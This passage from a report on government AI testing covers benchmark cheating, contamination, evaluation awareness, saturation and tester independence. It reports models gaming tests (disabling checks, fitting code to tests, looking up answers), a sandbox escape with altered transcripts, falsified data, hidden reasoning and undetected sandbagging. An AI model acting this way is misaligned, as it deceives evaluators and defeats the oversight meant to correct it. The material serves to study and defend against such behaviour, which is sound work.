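| Cybench (hacking contests) | 40 | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% of runs |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | 15 | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

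These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. The cases were also unevenly distributed, which the averages don't show. According to CAISI, all five successes from fitting code to the tests on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Those five were 1% of the 498 tasks, so this kind of cheating raised o4-mini's score by about one percentage point and didn't affect the other four models' scores. Both successes from reading later code came from another OpenAI model, o3. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks, and fixing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

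Models tried to cheat and failed far more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one part of the review tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer from clues in the question, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Agents also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring software restores the original tests before running them. A low rate of successful cheating can therefore be due more to good test design than to models rarely trying to cheat.

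CAISI then changed its procedures, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It decided to run coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it allows agents to install software packages and visit approved sites. It also rewrote unclear rules and began adopting a repaired version of CVE-Bench, whose developers had closed several loopholes. The old CVE-Bench instructions prohibited some reasonable research but did not say that an agent had to use the specified flaw. The new ones allow agents to inspect the target's source code and say that crashing the target in any other way counts as failure.

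Some evidence suggests that explicit rules help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated cyber challenges run by AISI, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But unenforced rules favor models that ignore them. CAISI recommends discarding runs that break the rules or automatically marking them as failures.

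British testers have since found attempts to cheat in every model they checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar automated search of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, which ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't contradict CAISI's much lower rates of successful cheating. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. It believes that no undetected cheating has raised its published scores, though it can't rule that out.

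It is unclear whether stronger models cheat more. AISI saw no consistent trend, and thinks that training methods matter as well as ability. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more often on benchmark tasks made impossible to solve honestly. AISI mostly gave models solvable tasks, which may explain the difference.

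### How well do the defences work?

Keeping questions private is the most obvious defence, and it is the basis of AITE. Angulo and colleagues argue that it closes only one of five routes by which an answer can reach a model. The table applies their categories to an imaginary private question that asks which gene causes a rare disease:

| Route | How the model could get the answer | Main defence |
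|---|---|---|
| Direct | It trained on the question | Keep the question private |
| Derivative | It trained on the published case report behind the question | Check the sources, or require the model to combine several |
| Temporal | The question asks for a prediction, but the discovery was made before training ended | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | It trained on many questions with the same pattern | Change the details and compare scores |
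| Acquired | It finds the answer during the test | Isolate the model and review transcripts |

PortBench's tasks are private, but if the programs that models have to rewrite are public, a model may have read their code in training.

"Semi-private" questions offer weaker protection. CAISI uses a semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 and says that a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. It also calls the set uncontaminated, but this degree of secrecy cannot guarantee that.

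Using new test questions protects against training contamination as long as they were written after the model's training ended. This protection is temporary because the next model can train on them. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers online.

Cutting off internet access prevents most lookups. CAISI reports that when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the performance of models with search tools fell by about 15%. But isolation makes a test less realistic, and it doesn't help if the answer is already in the test environment. CAISI once left a Cybench solution in a settings file, where agents found it.

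An agent may also break out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from the sandbox during a cyber test and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Investigators disagree about whether the models reached an answer key. An independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered, so someone reading only the transcripts could have been misled. Testers therefore need a separate record of network traffic that the agent can't change.

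Transcript review remains the best way to catch ordinary cheating, provided that reviewers check the agent's actions as well as its stated reasoning. The Decoder reports that in AISI's study, GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of such actions, because the model itself controls when it writes any. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

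### How private questions leak

Testing a closed model means sending every question to someone else's servers. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on machines it rented, so DeepSeek never received the private tasks. The American models in the same comparison ran on outside services, which did receive them. OpenAI offers eligible customers Zero Data Retention, a promise not to keep what they send, but testers can't check this from outside. There is no evidence that any company has trained on a government's test questions. If an American company did, its later models would have an unfair advantage over the Chinese models CAISI compares them with.

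A developer could train a model on the test without the answer key by having a strong model write the answers, as Wang and colleagues did when they contaminated their models. Leaks can also be accidental. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricted benchmarks can enter training through collections of scraped data, or when developers train one model on another's output.

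Repeated testing leaks information even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose Alder submits 20 versions of Wren to a private test of 200 problems, and each version has a true success rate of 70%. The standard error of one score is 3.2 points. If chance affects each score independently, the highest will be about 76% on average, and Alder could choose that version and announce its result. Real versions of one model tend to fail the same problems, so the highest score would usually exceed 70% by less. A tester can limit the number of submissions, publish all of them, as AITE promises to do, or give the chosen version a fresh set of questions.

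### The price of secrecy

Keeping questions private also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them, and mistakes are common in public benchmarks. OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, concentrating on tasks that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Specialists built both benchmarks, and there is no obvious reason to expect fewer errors from government staff working in private.

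Developers' internal tests have the same weakness. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra did not even give the number of questions in its private test of false statements (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

CAISI suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks while keeping the rest private. This would let outsiders judge the quality of the questions and provide a check for contamination. Suppose an institute publishes 60 questions chosen at random from 300. The two groups should be equally hard on average, so if a later model does much better on the published ones, it has probably trained on them. This check would detect only a large leak, because the gap between the groups has a standard error of 6.6 points for a model that scores around 70%.

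An institute can also publish old questions when it replaces them. Outsiders can then check past results, though they may find a mistake only after officials have acted on the score. The institute has to keep writing new questions, and each change makes it harder to compare scores over time. Angulo and colleagues favour publishing the procedure for generating questions where possible, so that others can produce new ones.

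If the current questions must stay secret, an outside auditor could inspect a random sample of them under a confidentiality agreement. If a sample of 50 questions from a large set contains no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the whole set are faulty. Such a check would have exposed problems on the scale of those in SWE-Bench Pro, though it wouldn't show that the test measures the right thing.

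Testers could disclose how they controlled each route of contamination without releasing their questions. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders code 41 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Of the 38 usable documents, none addressed all five routes, and only 5% fully reported their controls against direct contamination. The two coders often disagreed, so these figures are approximate. The proposed disclosure form accepts "unknown", which is often the only accurate answer when a developer keeps its training data secret.

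### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test before, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It could then behave better than it would with real users, hide an ability, or take risks because it treats the situation as unreal.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group LASR Labs and AISI, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. The researchers asked each model which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. The scores depend partly on the method, because a question that worked well for one model could leave another near chance. They also show only that models can recognise tests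 when asked, and a model may not consider whether it is being tested during a task.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports a May 2026 experiment on eight open-weight models, in which researchers added remarks about being tested to the models' reasoning or removed them. The answers changed only slightly. But Bharadwaj, on the Alignment Forum, describes work in which the company Goodfire and AISI found that such remarks were correlated with inflated safety scores in newer open-weight models.

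A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless programming habit more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. They then removed every detectable remark about testing from the models' reasoning. The habit was still 7 percentage points more common in tests for one model and 65 points for another. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that silent recognition is possible, but not how often it occurs in commercial models.

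This uncertainty already affects outside evaluations. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release in September 2026. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the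 test.

A drop in such remarks doesn't prove that a model is less aware of being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but cautioned that the newer model might be showing its awareness less.

Recognition also matters for capability tests, because a model that recognizes one could deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This makes a low score on a dangerous task less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being instructed to.

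More realistic tests are a partial remedy. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given its coding agent and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulations, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. A government tester would need similar records of real use to copy this method, and the developers hold most of them.

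## What happens when models score near the top of every test?

When every leading model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer shows which model is better. Researchers call this saturation. By July 2026, it had reached all three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which compared three American models with two Chinese ones. All five scored between 95% and 100% on those tests, but they were still far apart at rewriting programs and attacking software:

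| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Lowest and highest scores | Saturation index (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 55 | 95.5% and 97.7% | 0.95 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 97.1% and 100% | 0.85 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 58 | 95.0% and 98.7% | 0.84 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 90.4% and 95.5% | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 489 | 73.6% and 89.6% | 0.14 |
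| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 285 | 32% and 70.5% | 0.003 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Not published | 41.7% and 80.1% | – |
| ExploitBench (building attacks; four models) | 41 | 21.4% and 57.2% | – |

OTIS-AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the gap between the best and worst of the five models is less than one question. CAISI's figures are consistent with seven runs of the test (a score of 99.5% would be 209 correct answers out of 210). Repeated runs make each model's average steadier, but they still cover only the same 30 questions.

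The index in the last column comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, and applying it to CAISI's scores is a rough exercise, since CAISI did not set out to test the five best models. The formula is

index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²),

where the gap is between the best model and the fifth best. A result near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. The researchers calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so that huge benchmarks don't look healthy merely because of their size.

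They found that nearly half of 60 well-known benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. The exact share depends on that choice of formula. With the full number of questions, the benchmarks rank in much the same order, but only 18% stay in the same one of five bands, from "very low" to "very high". Keeping the questions private did not noticeably slow saturation. This is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, but it is a warning for programmes such as AITE that rely on secrecy, because a hidden test can still be too easy.

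### Why high scores carry little information

In the statistical model that CAISI uses to combine results, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. As ability increases, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Statisticians measure the information in an answer by dividing the square of that rate by the variance, which again gives p(1 − p).

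For a question that a model answers correctly half the time, this is 0.25. For one that it answers correctly 97% of the time, it is 0.029, or about one ninth as much. The tester therefore needs about nine times as many questions to estimate ability equally well. The table shows how many it takes to get a standard error of 25 points on CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success:

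| Success rate | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 190 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 300 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 540 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 1,700 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4,900 |

CAISI's three mathematics tests have 143 questions in total. For a model that answers 97% of them correctly, the standard error would be about 85 points.

Under the usual formula, a percentage has its smallest error near the top of the scale, but scores there also barely move when ability changes, which makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose Heron is 100 points better than Wren. On questions that Wren solves half the time, Heron solves 64%, and about 100 questions are enough to make that gap twice its standard error. On questions that Wren solves 97% of the time, Heron solves 98.3%, and the same comparison takes about 1,100 questions.

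Very hard questions are just as uninformative, because p(1 − p) is the same at 3% as at 97%. The most informative questions therefore change as models improve. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows this happening during the training of a single model and proposes choosing each new question according to the model's results so far. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) proposes a similar method for tests with partial credit, which tends to pick tasks with an expected score of one half. Both methods save money, but they cannot find a suitable question for a model that scores near the top on every question in the collection.

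### Mastery or a faulty answer key?

A model can fall short of 100% because it makes mistakes or because the test contains them. If 6 of 200 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and any model that scores higher must have given at least one of the key's wrong answers.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that such a ceiling can be much lower. The company found faulty checks in tasks that make up about 16% of the benchmark. If those checks rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%, yet CAISI measured 87.1% for Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Mythos Preview. Some correct repairs may pass the faulty checks by luck, and CAISI leaves out a few tasks and reports the share of checks passed. The models may also have seen the original repairs in training. The last few points on this benchmark are therefore poor evidence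 of skill at repairing software.

Evaluators can find a false ceiling by comparing models' failures question by question. If the best models all give the same "wrong" answer, an expert should check the key. If they fail different questions in different runs, the models are more likely to be at fault. On PUMaC, each of the five models missed between one and three of the 55 questions on average, but CAISI's averages don't show whether those questions were hard or flawed. The OTIS-AIME key is probably correct, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and GPT-5.5 matched all 30. However, a model that had trained on the key would match its errors too.

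Saturation can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark measures what it claims to, saturation is a sign that models have solved the task. UK AISI's basic-level cyber tasks may be an example, because The Decoder reports that every leading model has solved all of them since at least February 2026.

### Harder tasks, longer tasks and partial credit

The obvious response is to write harder questions. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in the same British tests and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%, so the institute could still compare them at that level. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a private company's set of cyber challenges with four levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Better models can still score higher at the elite level, but Astra scored higher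 on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model.

Testers can also make tasks longer. UK AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its narrow cyber tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. By May 2026, this method was close to its limit. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI couldn't tell how long a task had to be before the model would start to fail.

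The institute got that result with its usual token limit. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a length. A tight limit restores the differences between models, but the result then depends partly on how efficiently each model uses tokens.

Partial credit helps most when a test is too hard. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target in 41 tasks, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero. With credit for intermediate steps, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Simulated networks can be scored the same way. UK AISI and CAISI report that on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. Counting steps treats them all as equally difficult, though they aren't. Partial credit also can't distinguish between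 models that complete every task, because they all receive full marks.

When models score near the top of every test, testers can still compare how long they take and how much they cost to run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved UK AISI's newest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. An attacker could therefore make more than twice as many attempts with the newer model for the same money.

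### How quickly have government tests worn out?

Several cyber tests that governments use went from difficult to solved within months in 2026:

| Test | When it was still hard | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About March: no model had completed it | Mythos Preview completed it in April, and at least five models had done so by late July |
| Cooling Tower, another simulated network | April: unsolved | By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
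| ExploitBench | Early July: the best score in CAISI's table was 57% | OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt | GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

ExploitBench scores rose from 57% to 100% in more than one step. In late July, the leading American models averaged 76.2% in the joint British and American test, according to The Decoder.

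Zero Energy is the most striking case because the institute designed it to last. Constantin reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no planted way in. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

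The result has some limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was defending the network. Twelve successes in 12 runs also leave some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. Even with these caveats, the range is no longer useful for ranking the two models by success.

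Tasks used in studies with human participants also become too easy as AI improves. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that participants found very hard, even with eight hours and a chatbot based on a leading model from August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them with an AI agent.

### Linking old tests to new ones

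When an institute replaces a test, it needs some way to compare new scores with old ones. The usual method is to keep some tasks in both versions or have some models take both. Suppose the old tasks all have a difficulty of 1,000 points on CAISI's scale:

1. Wren solves 76% of the old tasks. Its odds are about 3.2 to 1, which puts its ability 200 points above their difficulty, at 1,200.
2. Wren solves 24% of the new tasks, so they must be 200 points above its ability, at 1,400.
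3. Heron solves half of the new tasks, so its ability is also 1,400.

Heron's score is now on the old scale even if it never attempted an old task. The link depends on Wren, which can solve some new tasks but still fails some old ones. If Heron had been the only model to take both tests and had solved all 20 old tasks it tried, the institute could conclude with 95% confidence only that Heron's ability was above about 1,320. Without an upper limit on that ability, the institute could not reliably estimate the difficulty of the new tasks.

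GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and both Astra models always did, so the success rates show that the Astra models did better than Sol but not by how much. Results from a model that solved it about half the time would help, as would a record of how far Sol got in its failed attempts.

The link also fails if the shared tasks change in difficulty. If Wren has trained on the old tasks, its score on them will overstate its ability, and the institute will then overestimate the difficulty of the new ones. A change of scaffold or token budget can cause a similar error. If the old test covers mathematics and the new one covers hacking, the calculation still produces a number, but it assumes that one ability explains both results.

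Both governments keep older tests so that they can compare new models with earlier ones. UK AISI uses 70 of its 96 narrow tasks for historical comparisons, and CAISI still includes results from older benchmarks such as Cybench and MMLU-Pro in its overall scores. These older tests add little information about the newest models.

### Can a public body keep up?

UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would roughly double during the five months it takes to build something like Zero Energy. For a new test to last another year after that, its tasks would have to be about 12 times as long as those that models can complete when the work begins. If that starting length were 12 hours, an expert would need about 150 hours for each new task. Few institutes could afford to time many experts on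 tasks that long. The tasks may need to be even longer, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend.

It is quicker to keep a test's design and replace its contents. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench needed only 20 recent flaws to distinguish between the company's models again. A government could prepare such a set every few months, since software makers keep disclosing flaws. It would need to include some earlier tasks each time, because one set's flaws may be harder to exploit than another's.

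An institute can also make an existing network harder. The Last Ones, for example, has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and UK AISI said in May that it planned to add active defences to its tests. In the summer, AISI released software that stops a test early once the result is precise enough, which could free computing time for the harder tasks.

An institute's saturated tests remain useful for weaker models. In July, The Last Ones showed that Kimi K3 could complete an attack that no model had completed in March. Saturated tests can also show whether a product meets a minimum standard. A hospital that needs software to read dosages correctly at least 99% of the time does not need to know which product is best. If a product reads 300 randomly chosen examples without an error, the hospital can be 95% confident that it meets the standard for examples of that kind. The product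 may still fail on handwriting or abbreviations that the test left out.

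## How independent are the testers?

Government testers can be independent of developers without being independent of the politicians they work for. Suppose the institute that tested Alder's model Wren takes no money from Alder and writes its own questions. A minister who wants Alder to build a data centre could still tell the institute to hold back a bad result. In another country, ministers might never interfere, but the testers might treat Alder leniently to get early access to its next model. Outsiders would see a missing or softened report in both cases, but the first institute needs protection from its minister, while the second needs a right to access the model.

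### What developers control

Developers have the most control over testers' access to models, because the five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI supply their unreleased models voluntarily. Keeping test questions private stops a developer from preparing for them, but it doesn't give the tester a right to access the model.

A company can legally refuse to give the centre access to a model before release. The centre would then have to wait and test the customer version, so any warning would come after the public had the model. Some proposed laws, covered in the next section, would give testers legal powers.

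A developer that refuses a pre-release test could still lose business. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI for a government platform called USAi. A developer that wants federal customers therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the centre, although NIST does not say that a refusal would count against it.

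Partial refusals are harder to spot. A company could hand over a model only a few days before release, or supply an early snapshot and withhold a better one. The company also decides when a model is ready for outsiders to see. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during an internal test. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that this happened inside a private research environment, before the government could have examined the models. Full cooperation with pre-release testing would not have prevented the escape.

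Testers depend on developers for continued access, which could make them lenient, but Britain's AISI has published results unfavourable to developers. When agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organisations in July, AISI named the Anthropic and OpenAI models responsible in its report. CAISI has published nothing comparable about an American company's model since its joint tests with Britain in 2024. The reason could be pressure, confidentiality or a different view of its job, but there is too little public information to tell which.

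Money is less of a problem, since both institutes are publicly funded and don't depend on fees from the companies they test. But OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A company may sincerely want a stronger government tester, but it would be awkward if the centre came to rely on the companies it tests to argue for its budget.

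Both institutes have also hired people from the industry. Paul Christiano, the American institute's first head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute from Google DeepMind. People with this background know how to get good results from a model, which outside testers often struggle to do. They may also have friends at a company they test, own shares in it, or hope to work there later. An institute can reduce these conflicts by publishing its staff's financial interests and not assigning people to test their former employers' models.

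### A chemistry test built with a company

Private companies also help to write the government's tests. CAISI worked on DualChem, the chemistry benchmark released in October, with Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses. They worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal body and a company do research together.

DualChem has 600 questions about "dual-use" chemistry, where the same process could make something useful or harmful. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop, Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

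The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that officials should analyse the results and make any policy decisions. This leaves the most important choices with the government. Scale still has a commercial interest, because Fenkell offered to build similar tests in any other field the government cares about, and worrying results from one test could help sell the next.

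Scale also has ties to the companies whose models it tests. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. DualChem relies on held-out questions, so any company connected to Scale would gain an unfair advantage if the questions leaked to it. There is no evidence that they have leaked. The centre could check for leaks by writing some questions of the same kind and difficulty that Scale never sees. If one company's models did much better on Scale's questions than on the government's, the centre would have a reason to investigate.

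CAISI has another research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. NIST says the work should meet the requirements of developers and data owners as well as researchers' standards. As a non-profit, OpenMined may have fewer commercial conflicts than Scale, but it still needs developers to cooperate.

### The White House moves closer

CAISSI has little formal protection from the government of the day. It took only a decision by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to re-establish the old AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. The following events of 2026 bear on its independence:

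| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | The centre gets a new director, who loses the job within days; Chris Fall replaces him | News reports |
| April | Lutnick invites two White House officials to help manage the centre | An unnamed official |
| Early June | The administration tells the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities | Unnamed sources |
| 17 July | The centre publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | Official |
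| 20 July | News of Fall's resignation | Confirmed |
| Late July | The centre and UK AISI publish results for Kimi K3 | Official |
| August | The White House finishes its testing framework but does not release it | News report |
| 17 September | The centre publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | Official |
| 29 September | President Trump orders a change of terminology from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" | Official |
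| 12 October | News of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | An unnamed official |
| 8 November | News that staff informally report to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Fall resigned as the centre's director after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST has also served as its acting director. Someone with two jobs has less time to defend a disputed result, and an acting director may be easier to replace than a permanent one.

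The centre's change of name in 2025 was much more important than the latest one, to CAISSI, because it came with a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The latest change came soon after the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which presents the new term as a general change of language.

Who the testers report to matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a story by the news site The Information. It identifies the two officials Lutnick invited in April as Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three officials moving to the White House would report to them. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

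A month later, sources told the Associated Press (AP) that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources did not describe a formal transfer, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Two news organisations with apparently different sources have described closer White House control, but the government has not published an order or organisation chart showing who can approve, delay or change a report.

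### Did the centre stop publishing?

Several unnamed people told a news outlet that the administration had instructed the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's (2026) article of 10 June in another outlet, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Five weeks after that article, the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and has since published two more assessments of Chinese models.

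One explanation is that the order covered only American models. The centre had not published a separate assessment of an American model since 2024, so such an order would have blocked future reports without interrupting the series on Chinese ones. But the assessment of GLM-5.2 also gave scores for two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If there was an order, it must have allowed such comparisons, or officials must have made an exception or dropped it by July. Alternatively, the original claim may have been wrong.

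The centre has continued to publish some work, so the Associated Press's report in November that it had "stopped publishing its research" was too broad. Fasano and colleagues confirm that its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September. On 16 October, the centre released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), written with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The document gives ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and sharing information with the public, for preventing and handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for. The draft guidance on uplift studies followed on 24 November.

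Guidance describes how developers and testers should do their work, but it can't replace test results because it doesn't show how any model performed. As of 5 December, the centre had not published a new model assessment for 11 weeks.

That gap is too short to prove that publication has stopped, since five months passed between the assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The timing also counts against the simple explanation that White House involvement ended publication. If Reuters' summary is right, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross in April to help manage the centre, before it published the July and September assessments.

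Members of Congress have been asking about missing reports on AI systems, but the Associated Press does not name the systems. If the members meant American models, the July and September assessments would not have answered their question. The centre could settle much of this by publishing a list of its finished evaluations, even if some results must stay secret.

### Whose models get a public report?

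Since September 2025, the centre has published six assessments of Chinese models, two each from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and no separate assessment of an American one. This may be partly because the centre doesn't need consent to test open-weight models, while American companies mostly keep their best models closed and may share early versions only if the centre keeps what it learns confidential. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the centre could still report on a closed model after its release, as it did with the comparison scores.

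The centre's instructions also push it to focus on Chinese models. NIST describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and research. Besides evaluating risks, it is meant to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help the United States dominate international standards. In a March presentation, NIST listed five focus areas for the centre, including encouraging the use of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China.

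The agency's remit is to support the companies whose models it tests and to treat some of their rivals as adversaries. A finding that damages an American company could make both parts of that job harder. The agency may still measure accurately, but independence from developers is hard to separate from independence from the government when the government wants the developers to succeed.

Officials' descriptions of the results have varied in tone. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, it wrote in a heading that the company's models "advance Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives". Its evidence was that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party claims as the American models did. This is reasonable to measure, but a fuller test would also have checked how often each model repeated misleading claims from other governments, including the American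 one.

The announcement about GLM-5.2 was more measured. NIST said the model seemed more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. The full report also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

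A high score doesn't prove that the tester is neutral, because a biased tester could have reason to push scores in either direction. Chatham House noted in July that the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. An official who favoured a ban could use a low score to argue that the models are inferior, or a high score on a hacking test to argue that they are dangerous.

Tests by other governments provide better evidence. The British and Japanese institutes' cyber results for Chinese models broadly agreed with the American centre's. The three governments are allies but have different political leaders. Anyone with enough computing power can also repeat the public tests, so a seriously altered score for an open-weight model would probably come to light.

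A false or softened result for a closed American model would be much harder to detect, because most outsiders can't get the version without safeguards, and any other testers who have it may be bound by their own agreements. The centre's independence therefore matters most for these models, and it publishes less about them than about any others.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House's testing framework is the likely source of practical details, such as which models qualify and what happens to the results, but it had not been released when CBS News reported on it in September.

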